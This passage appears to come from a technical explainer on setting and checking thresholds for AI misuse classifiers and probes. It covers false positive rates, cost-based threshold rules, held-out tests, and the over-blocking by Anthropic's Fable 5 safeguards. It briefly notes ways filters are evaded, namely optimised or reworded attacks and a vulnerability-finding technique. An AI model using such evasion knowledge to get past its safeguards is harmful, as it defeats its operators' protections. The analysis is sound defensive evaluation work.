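Few users send prompts as long as several novels, but many paste in a report or keep a conversation going for an hour. An operator can group benign test prompts by length and calculate the FPR for each group. Conversations need a separate test because a harmless discussion of security can look more suspicious as it goes on. The selected probe flagged 11.48% of benign multi-turn conversations about security and missed 26.25% of conversations that gradually became malicious, which gives a d′ of 1.8. The conversations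 were synthetic, and the 11.48% is consistent with 7 flagged out of only 61 benign conversations.

### A threshold set on the wrong benign prompts

Thresholds can also fail to transfer between collections of short prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* describes a linear probe on a middle layer of Vicuna 7B, mentioned earlier, which had an AUC of 0.933 but many false positives. Aiming to flag 1% of benign prompts, the researchers set the threshold on 805 general instructions unrelated to the test prompts, as many operators might reasonably do.

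The probe caught 89 of 100 plainly harmful prompts at this threshold. How well it separated them from benign prompts depended on the benign collection:

| Benign prompts | FPR | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| Harmless prompts chosen because models tend to refuse them | 15% | 2.3 |
| Harmless counterparts of the harmful test prompts | 26% | 1.9 |

A test on the general instructions alone would have shown the threshold working roughly as planned. The harmless counterparts are deliberately difficult, so few services would see a 26% refusal rate across all their traffic. But they fairly test whether the probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones on similar subjects, and it does this much worse than the first row suggests. Under the textbook model, raising the threshold until the probe flagged only 1% of the counterparts would cut the share of harmful prompts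 caught from 89% to about 32%.

The middle-layer probe responds to things other than harm. If it measured only harm, it would give two collections of harmless prompts similar scores, with an AUC near 0.5. When the researchers compared two such collections, the AUC was 0.792. A second probe, on an early layer, separated the two harmless collections with an AUC of 0.866 but separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUC of only 0.643. The researchers describe it as largely a topic detector. When attackers optimised prompts against the middle-layer probe, all 300 scored below its threshold, which no bell curve fitted to older attacks would predict.

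### Phrasing and trigger words

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven open models, each time with one collection of benign prompts and one of malicious prompts. Accuracy was always above 98% on new prompts from the same two collections. On collections not used in training, the probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

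An overly strict threshold doesn't fully explain these failures. One probe on Gemma 3 27B, which had been 100% accurate on familiar collections, flagged 16.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 20.8% of the benign instructions in a collection called Dolly. Its d′ for that pair is about −0.2, so it was slightly more likely to flag a benign instruction than a harmful request.

To find out what the probes had learned instead, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, the six probes that were retested let through 83% to 100% of them. The probes had apparently learned to recognise a style of instruction that was common in the malicious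 collection and rare in the benign one.

The probes also wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. On familiar collections of prompts, a much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate. High accuracy on those collections is therefore weak evidence that a probe has picked up the meaning of a request.

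Wang and colleagues' training data had only one source for each class, so a filter can easily learn to distinguish the sources instead of harmful and harmless requests. Developers can make this harder by training on many sources and including hard negatives. Kramár and colleagues did both, and their selected probe flagged far fewer than 40% of hard negatives, although the tests used different prompts.

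### Leaving out one dataset at a time

More training data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary questions and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email). After merging two similar datasets, Fomin trained linear probes on all the datasets but one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

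For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual test, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Under the textbook model, d′ fell from about 3.8 to 1.9. For probes on three other models, AUC fell by 8 to 17 points, to as low as 0.829.

The usual test is too easy because many datasets contain only one class. Six of Fomin's datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. A classifier using the same activations as the main probe identified the dataset correctly 89.1% of the time.

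If the activations represented source and harm separately, a developer could delete the information about the source. Fomin tried this by removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. So some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps identify attacks. Six other standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, didn't close the gap either, and the best gained 0.7 points. Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the whole gap, since switching off 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets hardly changed the AUC.

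David and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 29 datasets in their study of typos. Both studies used a linear probe on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, read at the end of the user's message, and both flagged prompts with a score above 0.5. Five entirely benign datasets appear in both, which allows a direct comparison of the false positive rates when each was left out of training:

| Left-out benign dataset | FPR in Fomin | FPR in David and colleagues |
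|---|---|---|
| Dolly (instructions) | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| OpenOrca (reasoning questions) | 2.0% | 39.1% |
| SoftAge (prompts for chatbots) | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Prompts Ranked (user prompts) | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| Enron (company emails) | 17.4% | 25.5% |

The FPR varies greatly between datasets, even though all the prompts are benign. The two studies mostly agree, but their rates for OpenOrca differ by a factor of about 20. The probes had different training data and slightly different training methods, and either could explain the gap. So even an FPR measured on data left out of training may change when the probe is retrained.

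False-positive rates ranged even more widely across the datasets that only David and colleagues used. Their linear probe flagged 0.5% of the benign instructions in Alpaca and 99.6% of the benign conversations in APIGen-MT, in which an assistant uses software tools. On another dataset of harmless tool requests, the linear probe flagged 92.7%, while a probe that took a weighted average over the whole message flagged 0.5%. An operator who adds tools to a chatbot would need to test the filter again before making the tools available.

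Some of these failures are problems with the threshold. If every score in an unfamiliar dataset is too high, the ranking within the dataset may still be good, and a higher threshold will restore a low FPR. Fomin's AUC of 0.912 may also be slightly pessimistic, because it combines scores from different probes, one for each left-out dataset, whose scales may not match. David and colleagues dealt with this by resetting the threshold for each of the seven left-out datasets that contained both classes, so that it always flagged 1% of the benign prompts. The linear probe then caught an average of 38.9% of the attacks, compared with 97.4% on familiar datasets. The separation itself had therefore fallen, from a d′ of about 4.3 to 2.0.

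Results varied widely around that average. The probe caught 93.5% of attacks in one dataset and 0.5% in another, a collection of prompt injections against AI agents. Tests that leave whole datasets out of training can be harsher than real use, since an operator can train on prompts from the service itself. They can also be too lenient, as Fomin points out, if the left-out dataset was built in the same way as one in the training data. None of these tests measures how well a probe works against someone who is actively trying to evade it.

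### Asking the model to classify the prompt

One partial remedy is to change which text the model's last activations respond to when the probe reads them. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at the end of this instruction. The system then discarded the instruction, so it did not affect the answer the user received.

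David and Fomin tested the method on nine held-out datasets that contained attacks, comparing the attacks with the same pool of benign prompts each time. The instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model that had started with a higher AUC. An instruction to sort the input into classes labelled only A and B did almost as well as the original for Llama and Gemma, and better for Qwen. An instruction to read the message carefully raised the AUC by less than one point for Gemma and Qwen and lowered it slightly for Llama.

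The wording of the instruction mattered much more at a strict threshold. At an FPR of 1%, the Llama probe caught an average of 31% of attacks without any instruction. It caught 51% with the labels "malicious" and "benign", but only 22% with the labels "A" and "B". The A and B labels had raised the AUC by 3.6 points, but they lowered the catch rate at the threshold where most operators would want to run the filter.

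The better wording adds only 29 tokens to each prompt, and it raised the Gemma probe's catch rate too, from 18% to 42%. The Qwen probe's catch rate rose by only 4.5 points on average, and it fell from 14.9% to 0.5% on a dataset of attempts to extract a secret password. Even with the best wording, the Llama probe missed about half of the attacks from unfamiliar datasets while flagging 1% of benign prompts. At that rate, a service with 10 million prompts a day would flag about 100,000 benign ones.

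## Choosing a threshold when both errors are costly

Even with thorough testing, a threshold that refuses fewer benign prompts misses more attacks. An operator can choose the threshold in two standard ways. The first is to estimate the harm of each type of error and pick the threshold with the lowest total harm. The second is to set a maximum share of benign prompts to refuse and pick the threshold that catches the most attacks within that limit.

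### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Measure the cost of each error against the correct decision. The cost of a false positive is the harm done by refusing a benign prompt instead of answering it, and the cost of a miss is the harm done by answering an attack instead of refusing it. Suppose that a prompt with a certain score has a probability p of being an attack. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cost of a false positive. Letting it pass has an expected cost of p × cost of a miss. The operator should flag the prompt if letting it pass would cost more, which happens when

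p / (1 − p) > cost of a false positive / cost of a miss

The left side is the odds that the prompt is an attack. By Bayes' rule, these are the odds before anyone saw the score, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the two curves at that score. Dividing both sides by π/(1 − π) gives the rule:

flag if likelihood ratio > [(1 − π)/π] × (cost of a false positive / cost of a miss)

Only the relative harm of the two errors matters, so the operator can estimate how many wrongly refused prompts would be as bad as one missed attack, without assigning a monetary value to either.

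In the textbook model, the likelihood ratio at a score of x is e^(d′x − d′²/2). Call the right side of the rule β. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

t = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

In the example of the service with 10 million prompts a day, one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the probe has a d′ of 3. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a benign prompt, β is almost 1, its logarithm is about 0, and the best threshold is 1.5, where the two curves cross. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, β is about 100 and the best threshold rises to 3.04.

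| One miss is as bad as | Threshold | FPR | TPR | Benign prompts flagged per day | Attacks missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 refusals | 3.04 | 0.12% | 49% | 12,000 | 514 |
| 1,000 refusals | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% | 117,000 | 232 |
| 10,000 refusals | 1.50 | 6.7% | 93% | 668,000 | 67 |
| 100,000 refusals | 0.73 | 23% | 98.8% | 2,320,000 | 12 |

In the third row, the filter flags an average of about 716 benign prompts for each attack it catches, far fewer than the 10,000 that the operator is willing to refuse. The average is lower because the filter can catch blatant attacks while flagging few benign prompts. The operator keeps lowering the threshold until catching one more attack would mean refusing another 10,000 benign prompts.

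A better probe reduces both kinds of error, however we weight them. If missing an attack is as bad as refusing 100 benign prompts, the best threshold for a probe with a d′ of 4 flags 0.08% of benign prompts and catches 80% of attacks.

### Fixing the false positive rate first

The alternative, which goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, is to set a limit on the FPR, choose the threshold that just meets it and accept whatever TPR results. Cunningham and colleagues did this when they set their filters to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats.

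This method needs only benign prompts, which every service has in abundance. The operator doesn't have to estimate π or judge how bad a catastrophe would be, and users can know in advance how often the filter will refuse them. Attackers can't change that rate, whereas under the cost rule they could make the service worse for everyone else by attacking it more. For example, if a miss is as bad as 1,000 refusals and attacks become ten times as common, the best FPR under the cost rule rises from 1.2% to 6.7%.

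Any limit on the FPR implies a judgment about how much worse it is to miss an attack than to refuse a benign prompt, even if the operator never works it out. With a d′ of 3, a filter limited to an FPR of 0.1% catches 46% of attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, this threshold is the best choice only if a miss is about 85 times as bad as a refusal. If one prompt in a million is an attack, the ratio is about 8,500. An operator worried about biological weapons would be unlikely to defend a ratio as low as 85.

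The next table gives the total daily harm from both errors, measured in refusals, for the same service and probe. It shows how much harm would come from misjudging how many refusals are as bad as one missed jailbreak.

| Threshold | Daily cost if a miss equals 100 refusals | Daily cost if a miss equals 10,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Best for a price of 100 | 63,000 | 5,150,000 |
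| Best for a price of 1,000 | 140,000 | 2,440,000 |
| Best for a price of 10,000 | 675,000 | 1,340,000 |

An operator who assumes a missed attack is 10,000 times as harmful as a refused benign prompt, when it is really 100 times as harmful, does nearly seven times as much harm as having no filter. Assuming 100 when the true ratio is 10,000 does nearly four times as much harm as the best threshold. The compromise in the third row does about twice the minimum harm in either case. A wrong base rate has the same effect as a wrong harm ratio, because when attacks are rare the threshold depends only on the base rate multiplied by the ratio.

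For moderate harms on a busy service, a fixed FPR is probably the better choice, since it is easy to explain and relies on the quantity the operator can measure best. For rare but catastrophic harms, it leaves out the main consideration, which is how many benign refusals are worth accepting to stop one jailbreak. Even a rough estimate of that number is better than leaving it unexamined. The two methods also work well together, because an operator can set a limit on the FPR, calculate how many benign refusals per jailbreak stopped it implies at several plausible base rates, and change the limit if the result looks indefensible.

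### How Google DeepMind weighted the errors

Kramár and colleagues used a version of the cost rule that doesn't assume the scores follow bell curves. They multiplied each error rate by a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average on prompts set aside for this purpose. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. They reasoned that attacks are very rare (they wrote "true negatives", evidently by mistake), that the filter should almost never flag ordinary prompts, and that occasionally flagging a hard negative is acceptable.

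These weights apply to error rates, and benign prompts far outnumber attacks, so they don't make one refusal ten times as bad as one miss. A ratio of 50 to 5 means flagging prompts with a likelihood ratio above 10. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the cost rule gives the same threshold when one miss is as bad as about 1,000 refusals.

The weight on hard negatives needs the same care, because its effect depends on how common they are. If hard negatives made up about 4% of benign prompts, weights of 50 for ordinary prompts and 2 for hard negatives would treat every refusal as equally bad. If they made up only 1%, refusing a hard negative would count about four times as much as refusing an ordinary prompt. At 10%, it would count about a third as much. This weight did not affect the thresholds, because the prompts used to set them included no hard negatives. It affected only the overall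 score that Kramár and colleagues gave each classifier afterwards.

They had started with a weight of 1 on missed attacks, found that the filters missed too many, and raised it to 5. They published the results for both:

| Probe | Weight on misses | Ordinary prompts flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Plain attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 5 | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 42.46% |
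| Selected probe | 1 | 0.21% | 2.01% | 16.71% | 69.61% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 5 | 0.1% | 5.37% | 9.74% | 27.61% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 1 | 0.05% | 2.01% | 23.67% | 60.09% |
| Plain average | 5 | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 47.56% |
| Plain average | 1 | 0.06% | 2.68% | 29.93% | 83.06% |

With the lower weight, the selected probe flags 49 fewer of every 10,000 ordinary prompts, but it misses eight more of every 100 plain attacks and 27 more of every 100 attacks rewritten as stories. The trade-off is much worse for AlphaEvolve's design, which already flagged so few ordinary prompts that the number could not fall much further.

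The textbook model predicts the selected probe's measured error rates quite well, even though Kramár and colleagues set the threshold on different prompts from the ones in the test. The probe's d′ for ordinary prompts and plain attacks is 3.8, and the two sets of weights correspond to likelihood ratios of 10 and 50. With these values, the formula for t gives FPRs of 0.61% and 0.17%, and miss rates of 10% and 19% on plain attacks.

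The weights can also change which classifier ranks best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, had the lowest weighted error when misses had a weight of 5, but came eighth when they had a weight of 1. Its error rates were the same both times, because it gives a yes or no answer and has no threshold to adjust. An operator therefore needs at least rough weights for the two errors when choosing a filter, as well as when setting its threshold.

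Kramár and colleagues also sometimes used hard limits on the FPR, but found the resulting measure confusing because it changed abruptly at the limit. In the AlphaEvolve search, they scored each candidate by its worst weighted error, with a weight of 200 for ordinary false positives and 4 for misses. By that measure, flagging 0.1% of ordinary prompts is as bad as missing 5% of attacks, and a candidate can't offset a poor result on one with a very good result on the other.

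### The Claude Fable 5 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a wide safety margin. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic justified blocking almost all biology queries by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

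The rerouting soon drew a backlash from AI researchers, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

The filters soon became stricter for programmers. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. After the US government learned of it and imposed export controls, Anthropic suspended the model for all users from June 12 until July 1. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so this miss probably did little harm in itself, but a miss can also lead to an operator losing permission to offer the model at all. Anthropic trained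 a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that this classifier flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic relaxed the biology filter in August and the cybersecurity filter in September, when it released Fable 5.1. Its published percentages are easy to confuse, because each counts something different:

| Figure | What it counts |
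|---|---|
| Under 5% (June) | Sessions with at least one switch to Opus, on any subject, whether or not the request was harmful |
| About 85% fewer (August) | All biology-related switches, in Anthropic's own testing |
| 85% less often (September) | Flags on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine |
| About 60% fewer (September) | Interventions by the cybersecurity filter per session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |

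None of these is an FPR. The first mixes correct flags with mistaken ones and averages over all users. If one user in 20 worked in biology or security, and the filter interrupted all of their sessions and nobody else's, the figure would still be 5%, assuming everyone had the same number of sessions.

Anthropic used the same 85% figure to describe one classifier update in two ways, first as a cut in all biology switches and later, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, as a cut in switches on benign elementary questions. Anthropic didn't give the rate before or after the update in either case, so the share of such questions switched could have fallen from 40% to 6%, or from 4% to 0.6%. Neither figure shows how the update affected professional biologists, since requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus.

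Anthropic also presents the 60% figure as a reduction in false positives, but attributes part of it to a decision to allow previously forbidden requests for Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Allowing these requests reduces the number of interventions even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

By November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

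The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a refusal, which helps to explain why a company might accept a wide safety margin in June and hold a model back in November. A more capable model gives an attacker more help, so a miss does more harm. Suppose one miss becomes as bad as refusing a million benign prompts. With a d′ of 3 and one attack in 10,000 prompts, the best threshold flags 51% of benign prompts, and the model is hardly worth releasing. With a d′ of 5, it flags 5.7%. When a miss is that harmful, most of the benefit of releasing the model depends on improving the filter first.

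### How many refusals are acceptable?

One argument for tolerating many refusals is that a missed attack could do enormous harm. Suppose that one missed attack in a million led to a disaster that killed a million people. Each miss would then cause one death on average. If a refusal wastes ten minutes and each death takes away 40 years of life, one miss is as bad as about 2.1 million refusals, and at the best threshold the probe with a d′ of 3 flags 61% of benign prompts. The operator can also relax the filter later if it refuses too much, but nobody can take back instructions for a weapon.

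Anthropic reports that its capability assessments found Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift" in biology, and warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. If so, a filter that lets through everything resembling research will miss the attackers who matter most. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, finds that biological capability keeps rising across generations of models, even when refusals count against their scores. Anthropic also says that blocking a wide margin of probably harmless requests offers some protection against jailbreaks. A trick that gets a request slightly past the filter often unlocks only something in that margin.

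Critics can accept this arithmetic but dispute its inputs. If only one miss in a billion led to the disaster, a miss would be as bad as 2,100 refusals, and the best threshold would flag 2.2% of benign prompts instead of 61%. Nobody has measured that probability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, notes that the assessment relies largely on subjective evidence and that Anthropic has disclosed no independent assessment. This doesn't show that the risk is small, and it could be higher than Anthropic thinks, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the filter is too strict.

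The ten-minute figure is also open to question. A student whose homework question goes to an older model may lose nothing, while a scientist who can't use the best model for drug design could lose months. A refusal that delays someone by a full day is 144 times as bad as one that delays them by ten minutes, so the acceptable number of refusals falls accordingly. Cremieux warns in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that alarm about biological risk, based on weak public evidence, could lead to restrictions that slow the discovery of new treatments. Delaying treatments also causes deaths, though their number is as hard to estimate as the number of deaths a filter prevents.

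In biology and security, the same knowledge can often be used for both harm and protection. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on snake venom. In security, refusing to help a defender find a flaw may leave it open to attackers, so a false positive can contribute to the harm the filter is meant to prevent. A strict filter can also hinder legitimate researchers more than attackers, because attackers can reword a refused request until it passes.

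Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends on the subject. A very strict filter is easiest to justify for a narrow set of requests that few people need and that could contribute to mass deaths. Blocking almost all biology was much harder to justify as a lasting policy, because most people it affected were asking about things like lab results and symptoms. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the over-blocking had become a running joke by August, and some users reported that sessions had stopped mid-task.

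### Making a false positive less costly

The operator can also reduce the harm of a false positive by having an older model answer flagged prompts instead of refusing them. Suppose that a miss is as bad as 1,000 refusals, and that an answer from the older model is only a tenth as bad for a benign user as a refusal. A miss is then as bad as 10,000 of these answers. For the probe with a d′ of 3, the best FPR rises from 1.2% to 6.7%, so the filter flags nearly six times as many benign prompts. But the total harm to benign users falls from the equivalent of 117,000 refusals a day to 67,000, and missed attacks fall from 232 to 67. This assumes that the older model's answer is of no use to an attacker.

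A high flag rate can be reasonable if the response to a flag is mild, so comparing Fable 5's flag rate directly with that of a filter that refuses outright is misleading. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found the visible filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but thought Anthropic was consistent and within its rights to use them.

How mild the response is depends on details that error rates don't measure. According to Anthropic's help page, after a switch the conversation stays with Opus unless the user changes it back, which may trigger the filter again because the original request is still there. The filter also checks files and search results, so it can be triggered by text that the user never typed. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has produced any output, including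 those blocked by the biology classifier. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for attackers, but benign users can also be charged for requests that the filter blocked by mistake.

Another way to reduce the harm from refusing benign prompts is verified access, which gives professionals a less restrictive filter after checking who they are. Anthropic runs one programme for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* does something similar for selected institutions. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

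The cost rule supports a higher threshold for vetted users because attacks should be rarer among them. If vetting reduced the base rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million, and a miss remained as bad as 10,000 refusals, the best threshold for the same probe would flag 0.12% of benign prompts instead of 6.7%. The actual share flagged would be higher for biologists and security staff, whose benign prompts resemble attacks. A miss may also be worse in this group, since a trained biologist can do more with a dangerous answer than a novice can. If a miss were ten times as bad, the best threshold would flag 1.2% of benign prompts.

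Vetting helps only people who can get approved. At release, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1, the version of the model with more permissive safeguards, only to a set of US organisations. Students, independent researchers and scientists at most foreign institutions still had to use the standard filter, and Anthropic doesn't recommend its Fable models for professional biology research.

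## Verifying a low false positive rate with a finite sample

Checking that a filter stays within an FPR limit of 0.1% takes far more benign prompts than most published tests contain. In a benchmark of 300 benign prompts, a filter with an FPR of 0.1% would flag 0.3 on average. Finding no flags is weak evidence that the filter meets the limit, because a filter with an FPR of 0.5% would also flag none about 22% of the time.

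### Tests with few flags or none

Suppose each benign prompt has the same probability p of setting off the filter, independently of the others. The chance that none of n prompts does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. With any higher FPR, a test without flags would happen less than one time in 20. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

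p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a filter flags none of n independently sampled benign prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate (FPR) is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a filter flags none of 100 benign prompts, its FPR could therefore still be as high as 3%. Supporting a claim that the FPR is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign prompts without a flag.

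Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not occur in a drug trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless.

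A filter that flags a few prompts can still support the claim if the test is larger:

| Benign prompts flagged | Prompts needed to support an FPR of 0.1% | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 0.06% |

A good filter is more likely to pass a larger test. If its true FPR is 0.05%, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of flagging none of 3,000 prompts, but a 76% chance of flagging ten or fewer of 17,000. The operator should fix the size of the test in advance, because adding prompts until the result looks good gives a bad filter several chances to pass.

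The calculation also assumes that prompts are independent, but prompts from the same user are not. If flags come in groups of five, 100 flags carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. Sampling one prompt per user avoids most of the problem.

### How many prompts an estimate needs

An operator who wants to predict the number of refusals needs an estimate of the FPR as well as an upper bound. The number of flags among n benign prompts follows a binomial distribution, with a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). When p is small, the standard deviation is close to √(np). About 95% of results lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so the margin of error, as a share of the FPR, is

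margin ≈ 1.96 / √(np)

The relative margin of error depends only on the expected number of flags, np, where n is the number of benign prompts tested and p is the FPR. Estimating an FPR to within a fifth of its value takes about 96 flags. If the FPR is 0.05%, getting that many flags takes about 192,000 benign prompts.

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, rounds 1.96 up to 2 and gives these sample sizes:

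| FPR | Within a half | Within a quarter | Within a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

Few published tests of probes use as many ordinary prompts as the 33,000 or so in Kramár and colleagues' test. Their selected probe flagged roughly 230 of them, which gives its false positive rate a relative margin of error of about 13%. AlphaEvolve's final design flagged only about 17 at its stricter setting, so its true rate could easily be 50% higher than the measured one.

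A small test can still show that an FPR is too high. The middle-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* flagged 26 of 100 benign prompts from its benchmark. The 95% interval is wide, from 18% to 35%, but it rules out the intended 1% for prompts of that kind.

### Setting a threshold from ranked scores

To set a threshold without assuming that scores are normally distributed, an operator can score a sample of benign prompts that were not used in training, sort the scores from highest to lowest, and count down to the target share. For an FPR of 1% and 805 prompts, the threshold is the eighth-highest score.

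Another 805 prompts from the same traffic would have a different eighth-highest score, so the threshold depends partly on which prompts were sampled. *FARE* (2026), a study of how to detect when a company has secretly swapped its image generator, gives the exact distribution of the true FPR when the threshold is the k-th highest of n scores. It is a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The mean is k/(n + 1), and the standard deviation is roughly 1/√k of the mean. With k = 8, that is about 35%, so the true FPR has roughly a one-in-three chance of differing from the mean by a third or more, even if the traffic never changes.

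The two middle rows of the next table use ranges from *FARE*, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Benign prompts | Target FPR | Rank of threshold | 95% range of true FPR | Safe rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 805 | 1% | 8th | 0.43% to 1.8% | 4th |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 50th | 0.37% to 0.65% | 39th |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10th | 0.05% to 0.17% | 5th |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100th | 0.08% to 0.12% | 84th |

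The last column comes from a rule in Tong, Feng and Li's *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). They simulated 1,000 datasets and each time set the threshold so that at most 5% of the benign examples scored above it. The true FPR exceeded 5% in about half the datasets. Splitting the data into five parts and averaging the results, a common precaution, didn't help.

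Their rule is to choose a stricter rank, so that the true FPR has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the target. Suppose the true FPR at some score is exactly the target α. The number of sample prompts above that score then follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and α. The safe rank is the largest r for which

P(r − 1 or fewer prompts above that score) ≤ 5%

In a sample of 805 benign prompts, about eight on average would score above the threshold that gives a true false positive rate of 1%. If the threshold is set at the sample's fourth-highest score, the true rate exceeds 1% only when three or fewer prompts score above that point, which has a chance of about 4%. At the fifth-highest score, the risk is nearly 10%, so the fourth is the safe choice. The filter then flags only about 0.5% of benign prompts on average. With a d′ of 3, this lowers the share of attacks caught from 75% to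 66%. A larger sample reduces this loss, because the safe threshold's average false positive rate is closer to 1%.

If the benign sample is too small, even a threshold at its highest score cannot verify a low false positive rate with enough confidence. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) calculates that claiming a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence requires at least 299 normal examples. With 150, a threshold at the highest score gives only 78% confidence.

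The same reasoning helps to separate chance from a change in the prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set their 5% thresholds on only 200 curated prompts, and calculated that chance alone could plausibly raise the measured rate to about 9%. Their Llama 2 probe flagged 19.8% of real users' prompts, which is too high for chance to explain, so the increase reflects the change from curated prompts to real ones.

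With a large sample from the right population, ranked thresholds can come very close to their target false positive rates. Berlin set thresholds on 59,706 legitimate credit-card transactions and tested them on 139,315 others. The thresholds meant to flag 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of transactions flagged 1.023%, 0.1005% and 0.0093%. The last result involved some luck, because only about six transactions determined that threshold. It flagged 13 test transactions, which gives a 95% interval of 0.0050% to 0.0160% for its false positive rate.

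Retraining usually changes the scale of the scores, as Berlin points out, so the operator has to set the threshold again for each new version of a probe.

### Attacks hidden in the benign sample

The easiest source of benign prompts is the service's own traffic, but some of that traffic consists of attacks. If a share ε of the supposedly benign sample is really attacks, then

measured FPR = (1 − ε) × true FPR + ε × TPR

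Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the filter catches 90% of attacks. The attacks then add 0.009 percentage points to the measured FPR. If the true FPR is 0.1%, the measured FPR would be 0.109%, so the error hardly matters. If the true FPR is 0.01%, the measured FPR would be nearly twice as high, and if it is 0.001%, about ten times as high.

The same errors make a threshold too strict. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) shows that they keep the true error rate well below the limit and reduce detection. Its method assumes that mislabelled examples score like the rest of their true class. For a probe with a d′ of 4 and an attack share of one in 10,000, a threshold that flags 0.01% of unlabelled traffic has a true FPR of about 0.005% and catches 54% of attacks, compared with 61% at a true FPR of 0.01%.

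The loss is much larger when attacks are more common than the target FPR. If 1.75% of the sample were attacks, as in ToxicChat, a threshold that flagged 1% of the sample could catch only about 57% of them. A threshold set on a clean sample with the same 1% target would catch 95%.

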